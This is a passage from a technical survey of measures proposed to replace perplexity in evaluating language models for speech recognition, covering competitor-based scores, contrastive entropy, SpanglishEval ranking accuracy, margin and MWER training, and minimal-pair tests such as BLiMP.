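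| Language model tested | Real WER | Estimate, mistakes collected with a unigram model | Estimate, mistakes collected with a trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 15.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Bigram | 4.8% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Trigram | 3.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

Both sets of estimates ranked the three models correctly. However, the trigram model had already prevented many of the recogniser's mistakes, so the rules collected with it made speech seem too easy to recognise. The estimates from the unigram rules were much more accurate for the bigram and trigram models, but showed little difference between the two. Replacing the bigram model with the trigram model removed 19% of the real errors but only 2% of the estimated ones.

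### The most probable competitor

Ito and colleagues used a much simpler competitor: the word, other than the correct one, to which the language model gives the highest probability in the same context. For the correct word w after the preceding text h, the difference is

d = ln P(w | h) − ln P(best other word | h)

It is positive if the correct word is the model's first guess. They divided each difference by σ, the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, and limited the result to a range between a lower threshold t₂ and an upper threshold t₁. The measure is the average over the text. With σ = 2, t₁ = 0.8 and t₂ = −2.8, three words might score as follows:

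| Correct word | Best other word | d | d/σ | Score after limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.81 | 1.90 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4 | −10.60 | −5.30 | −2.8 |

The average is −0.73. The limits are there because a recogniser will probably get the first word right and the third wrong, regardless of small changes in their probabilities. Perplexity would still improve if the third word became more probable, and a tenfold increase in that word's probability would cut the perplexity of this short text by more than half.

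In their first experiment, they made 47 language models by mixing a little text about sightseeing in Kyoto with a larger collection of other dialogues, and simulated a recogniser by adding errors to strings of speech sounds. In the second, they combined a model of telephone conversations with a model of television news in 11 proportions, and used each combination to choose among transcripts from a real recogniser.

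Ito and Kohda later replaced the two thresholds with a smooth curve. They assumed that the correct word has only one serious competitor and that the difference between the two words' acoustic scores follows a normal distribution. The probability of recognising a word correctly is then Φ((d + μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the correct word's natural log probability minus the competitor's. The mean acoustic advantage of the correct word is μ and its standard deviation is σ, both divided by the language model's weight. They averaged this probability over the text and called the result linguistic estimated accuracy (LEA). With μ = 1 and σ = 5, a word with a probability of 0.3 and a competitor at 0.4 has a 56% chance of being recognised correctly.

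The next table gives the strength of each correlation with word accuracy, ignoring the sign. The 2002 tests used cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity:

| Test | Language models | Perplexity or cross-entropy | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto dialogues, 1999 | 47 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Telephone conversations, 1999 | 11 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Kyoto dialogues, 2002 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Telephone conversations, 2002 | 11 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
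| Newspaper text read aloud, 2002 | 84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The same with a narrow search, 2002 | 84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The gains look large for the mixed models but were almost zero on newspaper text, where perplexity already worked well. In the narrow search, the recogniser discarded many correct words early, which weakened the link with perplexity more than the link with LEA.

These correlations are also too favourable to the new measures, because in every test the researchers tried many values of the thresholds, or of μ and σ, and reported those that gave the highest correlation on the same models. The best thresholds were 0.8 and −2.8 for the Kyoto dialogues but 3.1 and −0.1 for the telephone conversations. In the 2002 telephone test, the best values were μ = 15 and σ = 1, while measuring the acoustic scores directly gave μ = −2.6 and σ = 13.7. Ito and Kohda suspect that the values differed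 because they had measured only wrong words in the recogniser's list of 100 candidates. The researchers acknowledge in both papers that the measure is useful only if the settings are known in advance.

The average of d without limits or a curve did no better than cross-entropy on the Kyoto dialogues (0.57 for both), but somewhat better on the telephone conversations (0.77 against 0.66). So at least on the Kyoto dialogues, the gain came from the curve and not simply from including a competitor.

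### The spread of the predictions

Clarkson and Robinson began with two models with the same perplexity, 134.4. One was an ordinary trigram model with a word error rate of 37.9%. The other was a mixture of models trained on 42% of the data, with a word error rate of 39.3%. When they plotted how often each model gave the correct word a high, medium or low probability, the two curves were almost identical. They concluded that the difference in error rate had to come from the probabilities the models gave to the other words.

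They then tested several measures on 50 language models and recordings of broadcast news. Besides perplexity, they used the rank of the correct word in the model's list of predictions, and the entropy of each prediction, which is low if the model puts most of its probability on a few words. Their best measure combined the entropy H with the log-probability of the correct word and averaged the result over the text:

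C = −λ × H + (1 − λ) × log₂ P(correct word)

A higher C is better, and λ sets the weight of the entropy. Suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of 0.2. One gives the remaining 0.8 to a single competitor, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. The other divides it equally among eight words, for an entropy of 3.12 bits. With λ = 0.1, C is −2.16 for the first model and −2.40 for the second. The first model therefore scores better, even though its competitor is four times as probable as the correct word. Entropy measures how concentrated the predictions are, not whether they are concentrated on the right word, so C can be useful only as an average over many words.

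| Measure | Correlation with WER | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.955 | 0.840 |
| Average log-probability | 0.966 | 0.840 |
| Average logarithm of the rank | 0.967 | 0.846 |
| Average entropy | 0.799 | 0.602 |
| C with λ = 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.868 |

This table also gives absolute values. Perplexity did very well here, which left little room for improvement. Kendall's coefficient depends on how many pairs of models a measure puts in the right order. Assuming no ties, perplexity ordered 92.0% of the 1,225 pairs correctly and C ordered 93.4%, or about 17 more pairs. Clarkson and Robinson also chose λ using the same 50 models.

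More convincingly, they used C to build better models. They mixed 30 language models, first with the weights that minimised perplexity and then with the weights that maximised C. Maximising C lowered the word error rate in all four comparisons, from 38.2% to 38.1%, 38.0% to 37.9%, 42.3% to 41.9% and 41.8% to 41.6%. The overall difference was statistically significant, but too small to matter much in practice.

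### Next-word error rate

A more direct alternative is to count how often the model's most probable next word is wrong:

next-word error rate = positions where the first guess is wrong / all positions

In the three-word example above, only the first word is the model's first guess, so the rate is 67%. This measure does not require the scores to be probabilities. Because it ignores confidence, it would correctly rank the model with 95% accuracy above the one with 90% in the earlier comparison, which was based on the analysis by Veličković and colleagues. Perplexity ranked the less accurate model higher.

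Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, give two reasons why researchers did not adopt the error rate of next-word guesses. First, some applications use several suggestions for the next word, so having the correct word in second or third place may be just as good. One could count a word as correct if it is among the top few, but how many to allow depends on the application. Second, early models guessed wrong so often that their error rates were all close to 100%, which made the models hard to tell apart.

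Better models have weakened the second reason, but many next words are unpredictable even for a perfect model. A sentence that begins with "The" can continue in thousands of reasonable ways. An improved model might raise the probability of the right word from 0.001 to 0.01 without making it the first guess, so the error rate would not change.

Using the rank of the correct word avoids the need for a cutoff. But Clarkson and Robinson found a correlation of −0.985 between the rank and the probability of each word in a text. The rank therefore added very little information, which may be why it predicted word error rate only about as well as perplexity did. The telephone experiment by Ito and colleagues is more encouraging for next-word error. With a lower threshold of −0.1, their measure scored almost all wrong first guesses alike, making it close to an error count with extra credit for confident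 correct guesses.

### Contrastive entropy

Some models score a whole sentence at once without producing a probability. To turn the score into one, a researcher would have to divide it by the total for all possible sentences, which is usually impossible to calculate. Arora and Rangarajan (2016), in *Contrastive Entropy*, proposed a measure that such models can use. It compares the score s of the test text T with that of a distorted copy T′:

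contrastive entropy = (1/N) × [ln s(T) − ln s(T′)]

N is the number of words, or the number of sentences for models that score whole sentences. The unknown total would lower both logarithms by the same amount, so it cancels out. If a ten-word sentence has a log score of −40 and its distorted copy has −52, the contrastive entropy is 1.2 per word. A higher value means the model separates the true text from the distorted text more clearly.

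To make the copies, Arora and Rangarajan went through the text and replaced some words with random ones from the vocabulary, or swapped them with other words in the same sentence. They tested models on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank with 10%, 30% and 50% distortion:

| Model | Perplexity | 10% distortion | 30% distortion | 50% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-gram | 148.28 | 1.993 | 4.179 | 5.279 |
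| 5-gram | 141.46 | 2.021 | 4.198 | 5.308 |
| Recurrent network | 141.31 | 2.546 | 5.339 | 6.609 |
| Sentence model trained with 50% distortion | – | 1.978 | 3.961 | 6.477 |
| Sentence model trained with 10% distortion | – | 2.339 | 6.759 | 11.01 |

Perplexity and contrastive entropy rank the first three models in the same order. But the recurrent network and the 5-gram model have almost the same perplexity, while their contrastive entropies differ by about 25%. Arora and Rangarajan expected contrastive entropy to correlate better with word error rate than perplexity does, but they left testing this for future experiments, so it is unclear whether the network also makes fewer recognition errors.

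The sentence models were trained to separate real sentences from copies distorted in the same way as the test sentences, so their high scores partly reflect training on the test's task. The model trained with 50% distortion did worse than the 3-gram model on lightly distorted text, probably because it had never learned to reject small changes.

A developer can also double a model's contrastive entropy by doubling all its log scores, without changing how the model ranks sentences. Arora and Rangarajan therefore also report the ratio between the values at two levels of distortion, and count a model as superior if its contrastive entropy is higher and its ratio is higher or similar. But doubling the scores doubles both values and leaves their ratio the same, so the altered model would still count as superior.

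*A Compositional Approach to Language Modeling* (2016), by the same two researchers, used contrastive entropy to evaluate another sentence-level model, but few others seem to have adopted it. Researchers can also estimate perplexity for some of these models. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) describes models that multiply an ordinary language model's probability by a correction factor for the whole text. The unknown total equals the average correction factor over texts drawn from the ordinary model, so a large sample of these texts gives approximate upper and lower bounds on the perplexity.

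### Why perplexity remained the standard

None of these measures replaced perplexity, and Zeineldeen and colleagues were still comparing it with word error rate in July 2026. The studies do not fully explain why perplexity remained in use, but their results suggest several likely reasons.

Each measure depends on its choice of competitors. Applied to the word "bar" in Ueberla's example, they give these scores, where a higher score is better except for perplexity:

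| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Ratio to the similar-sounding word "are" | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Difference from the best other word (d) | −0.29 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Log-probability combined with entropy (C) | −1.75 | −2.27 | 1 |
| Contrastive entropy with random replacements | 0.41 | −0.14 | 1 |

The two models tie on next-word error rate, because neither ranks "bar" first. Model 2, which is less likely to confuse "bar" with "are", scores better only on Ueberla's ratio. The other measures do not distinguish "are" from "dinner", although the recogniser would hardly ever confuse "dinner" with "bar". Ito and Kohda acknowledge that any measure using only the language model has this weakness. They add that similarity in sound would be difficult to include properly, because it depends on the acoustic model. Researchers later avoided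 part of this problem by testing models on whole incorrect sentences that sound like the correct one.

The evidence for the new measures was also thin. Their inventors did most of the testing, often on a few dozen related models and with settings chosen afterwards. The improvements were largest for unusual mixtures of text and smallest for ordinary models, where perplexity already did well. Later experiments found that a power law related perplexity to word error rate even across different kinds of neural network, which probably made a replacement seem less urgent.

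Finally, perplexity is closely tied to how developers train language models. Serrano and colleagues point out that it is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. Next-word error rate cannot be used this way because it changes only when the model's first guess changes. But differentiability cannot be the whole explanation, since the combined measure C also varies smoothly, and Arora and Rangarajan trained their sentence models to separate real text from distorted text.

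Unlike perplexity, C also doesn't give the true probabilities the best expected score, because it rewards concentrated predictions. If one of two words follows 70% of the time, a model trained to maximise C with λ = 0.1 would learn to give that word a probability of about 72%. That might not matter for speech recognition, but it is a disadvantage if people also want to use the model to generate text or estimate probabilities.

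## Ranking the true sentence above similar-sounding ones

Most of the earlier replacements for perplexity either ignored how words sound or needed a speech recogniser to supply the competitors. Gonen and Goldberg (2018), in *Language Modeling for Code-Switching*, generated whole competing sentences from text and pronunciation dictionaries. Their test gives a language model a gold sentence and about 30 distractors that sound similar. Ranking accuracy is the share of these sets in which the model scores the gold sentence highest.

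Gonen and Goldberg built the test for code-switching, the use of two languages in one conversation or even one sentence. Ordinary speech recognisers transcribe it badly. When they played IBM's English recogniser a recording that began "yo le invité pa Easter" ("I invited him for Easter"), the transcript began "feeling betrayed by eastern lap". A good language model could help reject such output, but text to train one is scarce because people switch languages mainly in speech. According to the review *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), about 45% of papers on recognising code-switched speech use a language model.

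Gonen and Goldberg set three requirements for a measure. It should favour models that rank correct sentences above incorrect ones, it should not depend on the vocabulary, and it should not depend on a particular speech recogniser. Perplexity fails the first two. The WER of a full recogniser fails the third. Most earlier studies of language models for code-switching had used their own recognisers, so nobody could compare their results.

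### Building SpanglishEval

The resulting test set, SpanglishEval, takes its gold sentences from the Bangor Miami Corpus, transcripts of conversations among bilingual Spanish speakers in Florida. A program generates the distractors in four steps:

1. It looks up each word in an English or Spanish pronunciation dictionary and replaces it with its phonemes, or speech sounds.
2. It allows small changes to the phonemes, such as B to V or T to D, and occasionally drops one. Otherwise many Spanish sound sequences would match no English words.
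3. It converts the phonemes back into words from English, Spanish or both, favouring common words.
4. For code-switched distractors, it generates 1,000 candidates and keeps ten. It selects for longer words and for more words from the language that the gold sentence uses less.

Most sets have ten code-switched, ten English and ten Spanish distractors. For a code-switched distractor, the program alters only part of the gold sentence, but for a distractor in a single language it has to convert the whole sentence. Here is part of one set, whose gold sentence means "but I thought she was like very good":

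| Candidate | Type | Word errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| pero i thought ella fue like very good | gold | 0 | 0% |
| pero i thought a llevó alike very good | code-switched | 3 | 37.5% |
| peru i thought a of alike very could | English | 5 | 62.5% |
| pero azote la fue la que rico | Spanish | 6 | 75% |

Gonen and Goldberg discarded sets whose gold sentence had fewer than three words and sets with fewer than five distractors of any type. The final test data contain 1,000 sets with 30,811 sentences in total, so a model that guessed at random would be right about 3% of the time. The gold sentence is code-switched in 250 sets and in a single language in the other 750. There is a development set of the same size for choosing between versions of a model.

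### Results for standard language models

They trained seven LSTMs to predict the next word in the usual way, using the Miami conversations, English and Spanish film and television subtitles, or both. Each model's choice in a set is the sentence with the highest total probability:

| Training text | Perplexity | Ranking accuracy | WER of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish subtitles | 322.26 | 25.1% | 29.62% |
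| English subtitles | 314.04 | 30.3% | 32.51% |
| Everything, with the conversations last in each pass | 76.97 | 49.2% | 14.13% |
| Everything, shuffled | 68.72 | 51.4% | 13.89% |
| Conversations | 43.42 | 57.9% | 12.18% |
| Conversations, with a larger vocabulary | 45.79 | 58.8% | 12.49% |
| Subtitles first, then conversations | 40.11 | 65.4% | 10.17% |

The larger vocabulary tested the second requirement. Gonen and Goldberg added the words of the subtitles to the model trained on conversations, without training it on them. Perplexity rose from 43.42 to 45.79, while ranking accuracy went from 57.9% to 58.8%, a difference of only nine sets. If nothing else changed between the two models, the earlier formula for words that never occur in the text implies that the new words took about 1 − 43.42/45.79, or 5%, of the probability. That loss could change the model's choice only between nearly tied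 sentences of different lengths.

Perplexity and ranking accuracy agree on the order of 20 of the 21 pairs of models. The exception is the pair that differs in vocabulary. The same model is the best of the seven on both measures. This agreement is not very surprising, since the perplexities range from 40 to 322, but it means the experiment offers little evidence that standard models with low perplexity rank sentences badly. A model's two scores may also come from different copies of it, because Gonen and Goldberg selected the best copy for each measure separately.

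They also state that WER "correlates perfectly" with ranking accuracy, but their results include two exceptions. The English model has a higher ranking accuracy than the Spanish model (30.3% against 25.1%) but a worse WER (32.51% against 29.62%). The larger vocabulary slightly improved accuracy but slightly worsened WER.

This WER counts the differences between the gold sentence and the candidate the model chose, not errors in transcribing recordings. It therefore depends on which distractors the program generated. A distractor in the wrong language shares few words with the gold sentence, while a code-switched one can share most of them. If sentence length makes little difference, a wrong choice by the English model had about 47% of its words wrong, and one by the Spanish model about 40%. Gonen and Goldberg recommend accuracy as the main score for this reason.

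### Training a model to rank

Since the test requires only a ranking, a model for it does not have to output probabilities. Gonen and Goldberg trained a second kind of model that gives each sentence a single score. One LSTM processes the sentence forwards and another processes it backwards, and the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in their final states. The program generated distractors for the training sentences too, and training minimised this loss over each set:

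loss = Σ max(0, WER(gold, sᵢ) − [score(gold) − score(sᵢ)]), over every distractor sᵢ

The part in square brackets is the gold sentence's lead over the distractor. WER(gold, sᵢ) is the lead it needs, or margin, which is larger for distractors with more wrong words. If the lead is at least as large as the margin, the distractor adds nothing to the loss. With invented scores, the example set works out like this:

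| Distractor | Its score | Lead of the gold sentence, which scores 1.0 | Lead needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-switched | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| English | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Training would now lower the Spanish and code-switched distractors' scores relative to the gold sentence's, and leave the English one alone.

In *Large Margin Neural Language Model*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) show why the loss has to stop at zero. They first tried raising the log-probability of correct sentences and lowering the average log-probability of wrong ones. That loss has no lower limit, because a wrong sentence can always become less probable. Training was unstable, and on development data the correct sentences were no more likely to score above their competitors than below them. A loss with a fixed margin solved the problem.

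On SpanglishEval, the best standard model reached 65.4% accuracy. The ranking model trained only on conversations reached 70.5%, and one trained first on subtitles and then on conversations reached 75.5%. With only a quarter of the conversations, a ranking model that had started with subtitles still reached 67.7%. The best ranking model's wrong choices were probably also closer to the true sentence, since the margin penalises distant distractors more. Judging by WER divided by the share of wrong choices, about 23% of the words in its wrong choices were wrong, compared with 29% for the best standard model.

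Most of the improvement came from code-switched gold sentences. The published breakdown gives the best ranking model 75.33% on these, but no whole number of correct answers out of 250 sets gives that percentage. It seems to have been swapped with the adjacent figure for the development data, 74.40%, because switching the two makes the parts add up to the overall scores. If so, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 74.4% on code-switched gold sentences and from 71.3% to 75.9% on the others. The standard model had often given a higher probability to a sentence in one language, even when it made little sense. For example, it ranked "and in front of everybody muscle too" above the correct "and in front of everybody me saltó".

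### Traces of the generator

The same program made the distractors in the ranking models' training and test data, which gave the models a large advantage. They could have learned to spot patterns in the program's output, such as a preference for certain words, instead of learning what bilingual people say. That skill would be useless with a real recogniser, which makes different mistakes. Gonen and Goldberg raise this problem themselves and call their results an optimistic estimate.

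To check whether the program's choice of words gave its sentences away, they trained a ranking model on bags of words, which keep the words of each sentence but not their order. If word choice were enough to identify the program's sentences, this model should have done nearly as well as the full one. It got 47.4%, far below the full model's 75.5%, and they concluded that most of the improvement would probably carry over to real speech recognition.

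The check is reassuring about word choice but does not rule out other traces. An accuracy of 47.4% is still about 15 times the rate for random guessing, and close to that of one standard model trained on all the text. Some of that accuracy must come from legitimate knowledge of which words people use together, but the experiment does not measure how much. Because a bag of words ignores word order, the check also cannot detect traces there, such as at the point where an altered part of a sentence meets the original. The ranking models also differ from the standard ones in processing each sentence in both directions, so the 10-point gain cannot all be credited to the new loss.

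Gonen and Goldberg describe a better experiment, which would train a model on artificial distractors and test it on the output of a real recogniser for code-switched speech. They did not have such a recogniser, and using one would have made the test specific to that system.

### Unknown words and sentence length

SpanglishEval still works when a model's vocabulary contains extra words, but missing words are a problem. Gonen and Goldberg put every word of the test data into the models' vocabularies, including words that never occurred in training, so that no sentence would have a probability of zero. They left the handling of unknown words for future work. An untrained word gets a low probability wherever it occurs, which makes the test easier if the word is in a distractor and harder if it is in the gold sentence. The test may therefore not be equally difficult for two models with different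 training vocabularies.

Scoring sentences by total probability also favours short ones, since each extra word can only lower the total. Huang and colleagues give an example from the *Wall Street Journal* in which the correct sentence ends "plus a two percent administrative fee". A standard language model gave it a log-probability of −144.74. A candidate without "a" and "fee" scored −144.53, so it ranked higher. A working recogniser offsets this with an acoustic score and a tuned word penalty, but SpanglishEval has neither.

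Dividing by the number of words is the obvious remedy, but it creates the opposite bias. A ten-word sentence with a log-probability of −40 averages −4.0 per word. Adding an easily predicted word with a log-probability of −1 raises the average to −3.7, whether or not the speaker said it. Huang and colleagues found that dividing by length helped substantially when they ranked candidate translations, but Sterner and Teufel (2025) did not do so in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* because an earlier study had found it ineffective.

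### Ranking a recogniser's own candidates

Huang and colleagues had already trained language models on the mistakes of a real recogniser and tested them on real recordings. In this method, which speech researchers call discriminative rescoring, the recogniser lists its best candidates and a model trained to tell good transcripts from bad ones rescores them. They started from a language model trained on web text and trained it to score each correct transcript at least 1 nat above every wrong candidate, which makes the correct transcript at least 2.7 times as probable. A second version also trained the model to score candidates with fewer errors above those with more.

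| Language model | Perplexity, *Wall Street Journal* | WER | Perplexity, noisy speech | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.69% | – | 20.90% |
| Standard | 205 | 6.59% | 253 | 20.07% |
| Standard, adapted to the transcripts | 158 | 6.34% | 226 | 20.03% |
| Margin between correct and wrong | 564 | 5.56% | 2,095 | 19.62% |
| Margin between all pairs | 348 | 5.48% | 1,153 | 19.49% |

Both margin-trained models made fewer errors than the standard ones despite much higher perplexities. The contrast was more extreme in a translation experiment, where perplexity rose from 89 to 3.7 million while BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, improved from 32.0 to 33.1.

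The sentence about the administrative fee shows how this can happen. Training with a margin lowered the log-probability of the correct sentence from −144.74 to −162.61, which makes its perplexity worse. It lowered the incomplete candidate's log-probability even more, from −144.53 to −172.66, so the correct sentence went from 0.2 nats behind to 10 nats ahead. The loss depends only on such differences, so it does not keep the probability of correct text high. The power law between perplexity and WER held for models trained to predict text, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for models trained with a margin.

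On the recordings, the better margin-trained model made 14% fewer errors than the adapted standard model on the newspaper task and 3% fewer on noisy speech. The equivalent reduction on SpanglishEval was 45%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the smaller gains on the recordings are consistent with the description of the SpanglishEval figures as optimistic.

#### Larger models and unfamiliar recordings

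Later studies mostly use minimum word error rate (MWER) training. The scores of a recording's candidates are converted into probabilities that add up to 1, and training minimises the expected number of errors:

expected errors = Σ P(candidate) × errors in the candidate

If one candidate has one error and another has three, giving each a probability of 0.5 means two expected errors. Shifting the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces this to 1.4.

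Shivakumar, Kolehmainen and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition Rescoring with Large Speech-Text Foundation Models*, applied this to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used it to choose among ten candidates from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on difficult LibriSpeech recordings. Without MWER training, the model reduced WER only from 5.32% to 5.27%. After MWER training on other audiobook recordings, it reduced WER to 5.12%. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 3.86%, so both versions missed most of the possible improvement.

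The same MWER training did harm on recordings of meetings, which sound quite different from audiobooks. With another recogniser, the language model cut errors on these recordings by about 5% before the training, but afterwards increased them by 7% or 16%, depending on the microphone. The training helped on two other unfamiliar collections. A model trained to rank can evidently become too specialised in the mistakes it has seen, even when they come from a real recogniser rather than a program like SpanglishEval's.

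Good recognisers also make few mistakes on their own training data, which can make it hard to improve them by training on their own candidates. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, tried this with MWER training. Picking the best candidate every time would have improved WER on the training recordings by 0.007 percentage points, so the candidates offered almost nothing to learn from. After training, WER on new recordings rose by 6 to 9 points. Using RoBERTa, a language model trained only to fill in hidden words, to help choose among 128 candidates instead cut WER from 5.96% to 5.42%.

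*Myovox* (2026), which reconstructs speech from the electrical activity of facial muscles, avoids this problem by splitting the training data in two and decoding each half with a model trained on the other. This produced realistic mistakes, whereas the decoder gets only about 1% of words wrong on data it was trained on. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the resulting lists of candidates to output the correct transcript, cut the word error rate on the test data from 23.26% to 18.53%. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 9.30%. All the data came from one person. To check for memorisation, the researcher counted how often the model produced a correct transcript that was missing from the list, and found no cases.

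#### Artificial mistakes and real code-switched speech

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Training with LLM-generated Near-Misses for Robust Code-Switching Speech Recognition*, came close to the experiment that Gonen and Goldberg had wanted. They trained a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper to score the correct code-switched transcript above artificial near-misses. They made the near-misses by replacing words at or near a change of language with alternatives from the recogniser's own candidates or from a large language model. Their test for Mandarin mixed with English used recordings of people reading aloud.

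Ordinary training with extra weight on the same words gave an error rate of 16.42%, and MWER training gave 15.75%. Ranking against near-misses, combined with the extra weight, gave 14.06%. On Vietnamese medical speech with English terms, the three rates were 24.21%, 23.82% and 21.87%. Training with artificial distractors can therefore reduce errors on real recordings, although the model tested was a speech recogniser and not a separate language model.

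The quality of the near-misses mattered more than their number. Adding all the large language model's suggestions unfiltered raised the average from 1.4 to 6 near-misses per recording, but the error rate for Mandarin and English rose slightly, from 14.93% to 15.06%. The best result came from keeping about four that sounded similar, were spelled differently enough, and were rated plausible by the recogniser given the recording. SpanglishEval doesn't check its distractors against audio in this way, so some may be much easier to reject than a recogniser's real mistakes.

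### Pairs with one deliberate error

SpanglishEval's method of scoring a correct sentence against a wrong one comes partly from machine translation. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) tests systems on contrastive translation pairs, each made up of a human translation and a copy with one deliberate error. A system passes if it gives the human translation the higher probability. The test set, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 English–German pairs. The errors include a verb that does not agree with its subject, a missing or added negation, and a name with two letters swapped.

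Because each pair isolates one error, the results can show what a system is bad at. Three systems had similar BLEU scores, between 26.0 and 26.7 on the 2016 test data. One translated into subword tokens and the other two into single characters. The character systems were better at unfamiliar names, with accuracies of 98.3% and 98.6% against 96.1%. But when more than 15 words separated a verb from its subject, they chose the correct verb form in 82.3% and 85.2% of pairs, compared with 90.7% for the subword system.

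Sennrich warns that such a test does not measure the overall quality of a translation system, which has to produce its own sentence. One system scored a German sentence with the wrong verb form, "hatten", above the same sentence with the correct form, "hatte", but its own translation used a different word order and was correct. This objection is weaker in speech recognition, where the language model often does choose between given candidates.

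Sterner and Teufel applied the same principle to code-switching in 11 pairs of languages. They took real sentences, mostly from Twitter, and translated a word next to the point where the language changes. In one German–English example, "maybe etwas leiser singen" ("maybe sing a bit more quietly") becomes "maybe a little leiser singen". The test measures whether a model's probabilities reflect where bilingual people switch languages. It doesn't measure whether the model would help a recogniser, because the two versions need not sound alike.

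They also measured human accuracy, which Gonen and Goldberg did not. Five bilingual participants identified the original German–English sentence in 76% to 85% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters got 74.8%, and smaller Llama models got between 62.9% and 73.2%. For Chinese and English, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Some of the errors come from the test itself. When one of the researchers checked 100 German–English pairs, only about 64 were both genuinely code-switched and free of mistakes that would give away the altered sentence. In 22 of 335 pairs, all three people who judged the pair chose the altered version, and the largest Llama model tended to agree with them. A model that always agreed with bilingual speakers would be marked wrong on those pairs.

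## Minimal pairs and multiple-choice tests for large language models

In SpanglishEval, a model has to score a real sentence above about 30 others that sound similar. Many tests of large language models apply the same principle to grammar and general knowledge. Some use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect and only one of which is acceptable. Others use multiple-choice questions. Both measure how often the model ranks the correct option first.

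Ranking became a standard method partly because it works on base models without further training. A base model may not follow an instruction to answer a question, but it assigns a probability to every candidate answer. Ranking also makes it easier to compare models with different tokenisers, since the test compares probabilities only within each model.

### Verbs and their subjects

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether models could choose the right form of an English verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. A model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

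Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, used this test to compare an LSTM with a transformer. Both had four layers and the same vocabulary, so their perplexities are comparable. The transformer had the better perplexity, 71.39 against 75.17, but the LSTM chose the right verb form more often. Its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. Gonen and Goldberg cite this result to argue against relying on perplexity.

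The two perplexities differ by only 0.05 nats per word, averaged over all words. Few of those words are verbs separated from their subjects by an attractor, so the transformer could easily predict most words better and these verbs worse. But this case is weak evidence on its own, because Tran and colleagues compared one small model of each kind, both were accurate most of the time, and the LSTM's lead was slight.

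Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They trained several kinds of model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words of news and gave them 34 sets of grammar tests. Many of these tests require more than one correct comparison. For example, readers often stumble at "found" in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", because they first take "kicked" as the main verb. To pass, a model must assign "found" a higher probability when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", and also when "who was" comes before "kicked". Adding "who was" must also raise the probability by a smaller factor with "forgotten" than with "kicked". Random guessing would pass about 25% of the tests overall.

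One of the models was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which learns from sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. It had a higher perplexity than an ordinary LSTM on all four training sets, yet did clearly better on the grammar tests:

| Training text | LSTM perplexity | RNNG perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 98.2 | 122.5 |
| 5 million words | 65.5 | 86.7 |
| 14 million words | 59.1 | 71.1 |
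| 42 million words | 57.1 | 69.6 |

The two models in each row used the same vocabulary, but the rows are harder to compare with each other because the vocabulary grew with the training text. The transformers in the study used GPT-2's subword tokens, which came from a much larger collection of text. When the researchers trained transformers on whole words instead, perplexity remained good but the grammar scores fell sharply.

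*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) avoided this problem by using one subword vocabulary for all its models. Models trained on the same text had very similar perplexities but very different grammar scores. In *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022), some models trained with grammatical structure had better perplexity but lower accuracy than others. Both papers calculated the perplexity of these models using the correct grammatical analysis of each test sentence, so the figures are approximate. All these studies used small models, but together they make it unlikely that Tran and colleagues' result was a fluke.

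### BLiMP

Early tests covered only a few points of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English minimal pairs, 1,000 for each of 67 contrasts. Linguists wrote a template for each contrast, and a program filled it with words from a list of more than 3,000. The two sentences in a pair differ in at most one item from that list and contain the same number of items, which removes most of the bias towards short sentences.

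The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher total probability. The next table shows five of the 12 categories, with accuracies for an LSTM, GPT-2 and individual people:

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 85.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
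| The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

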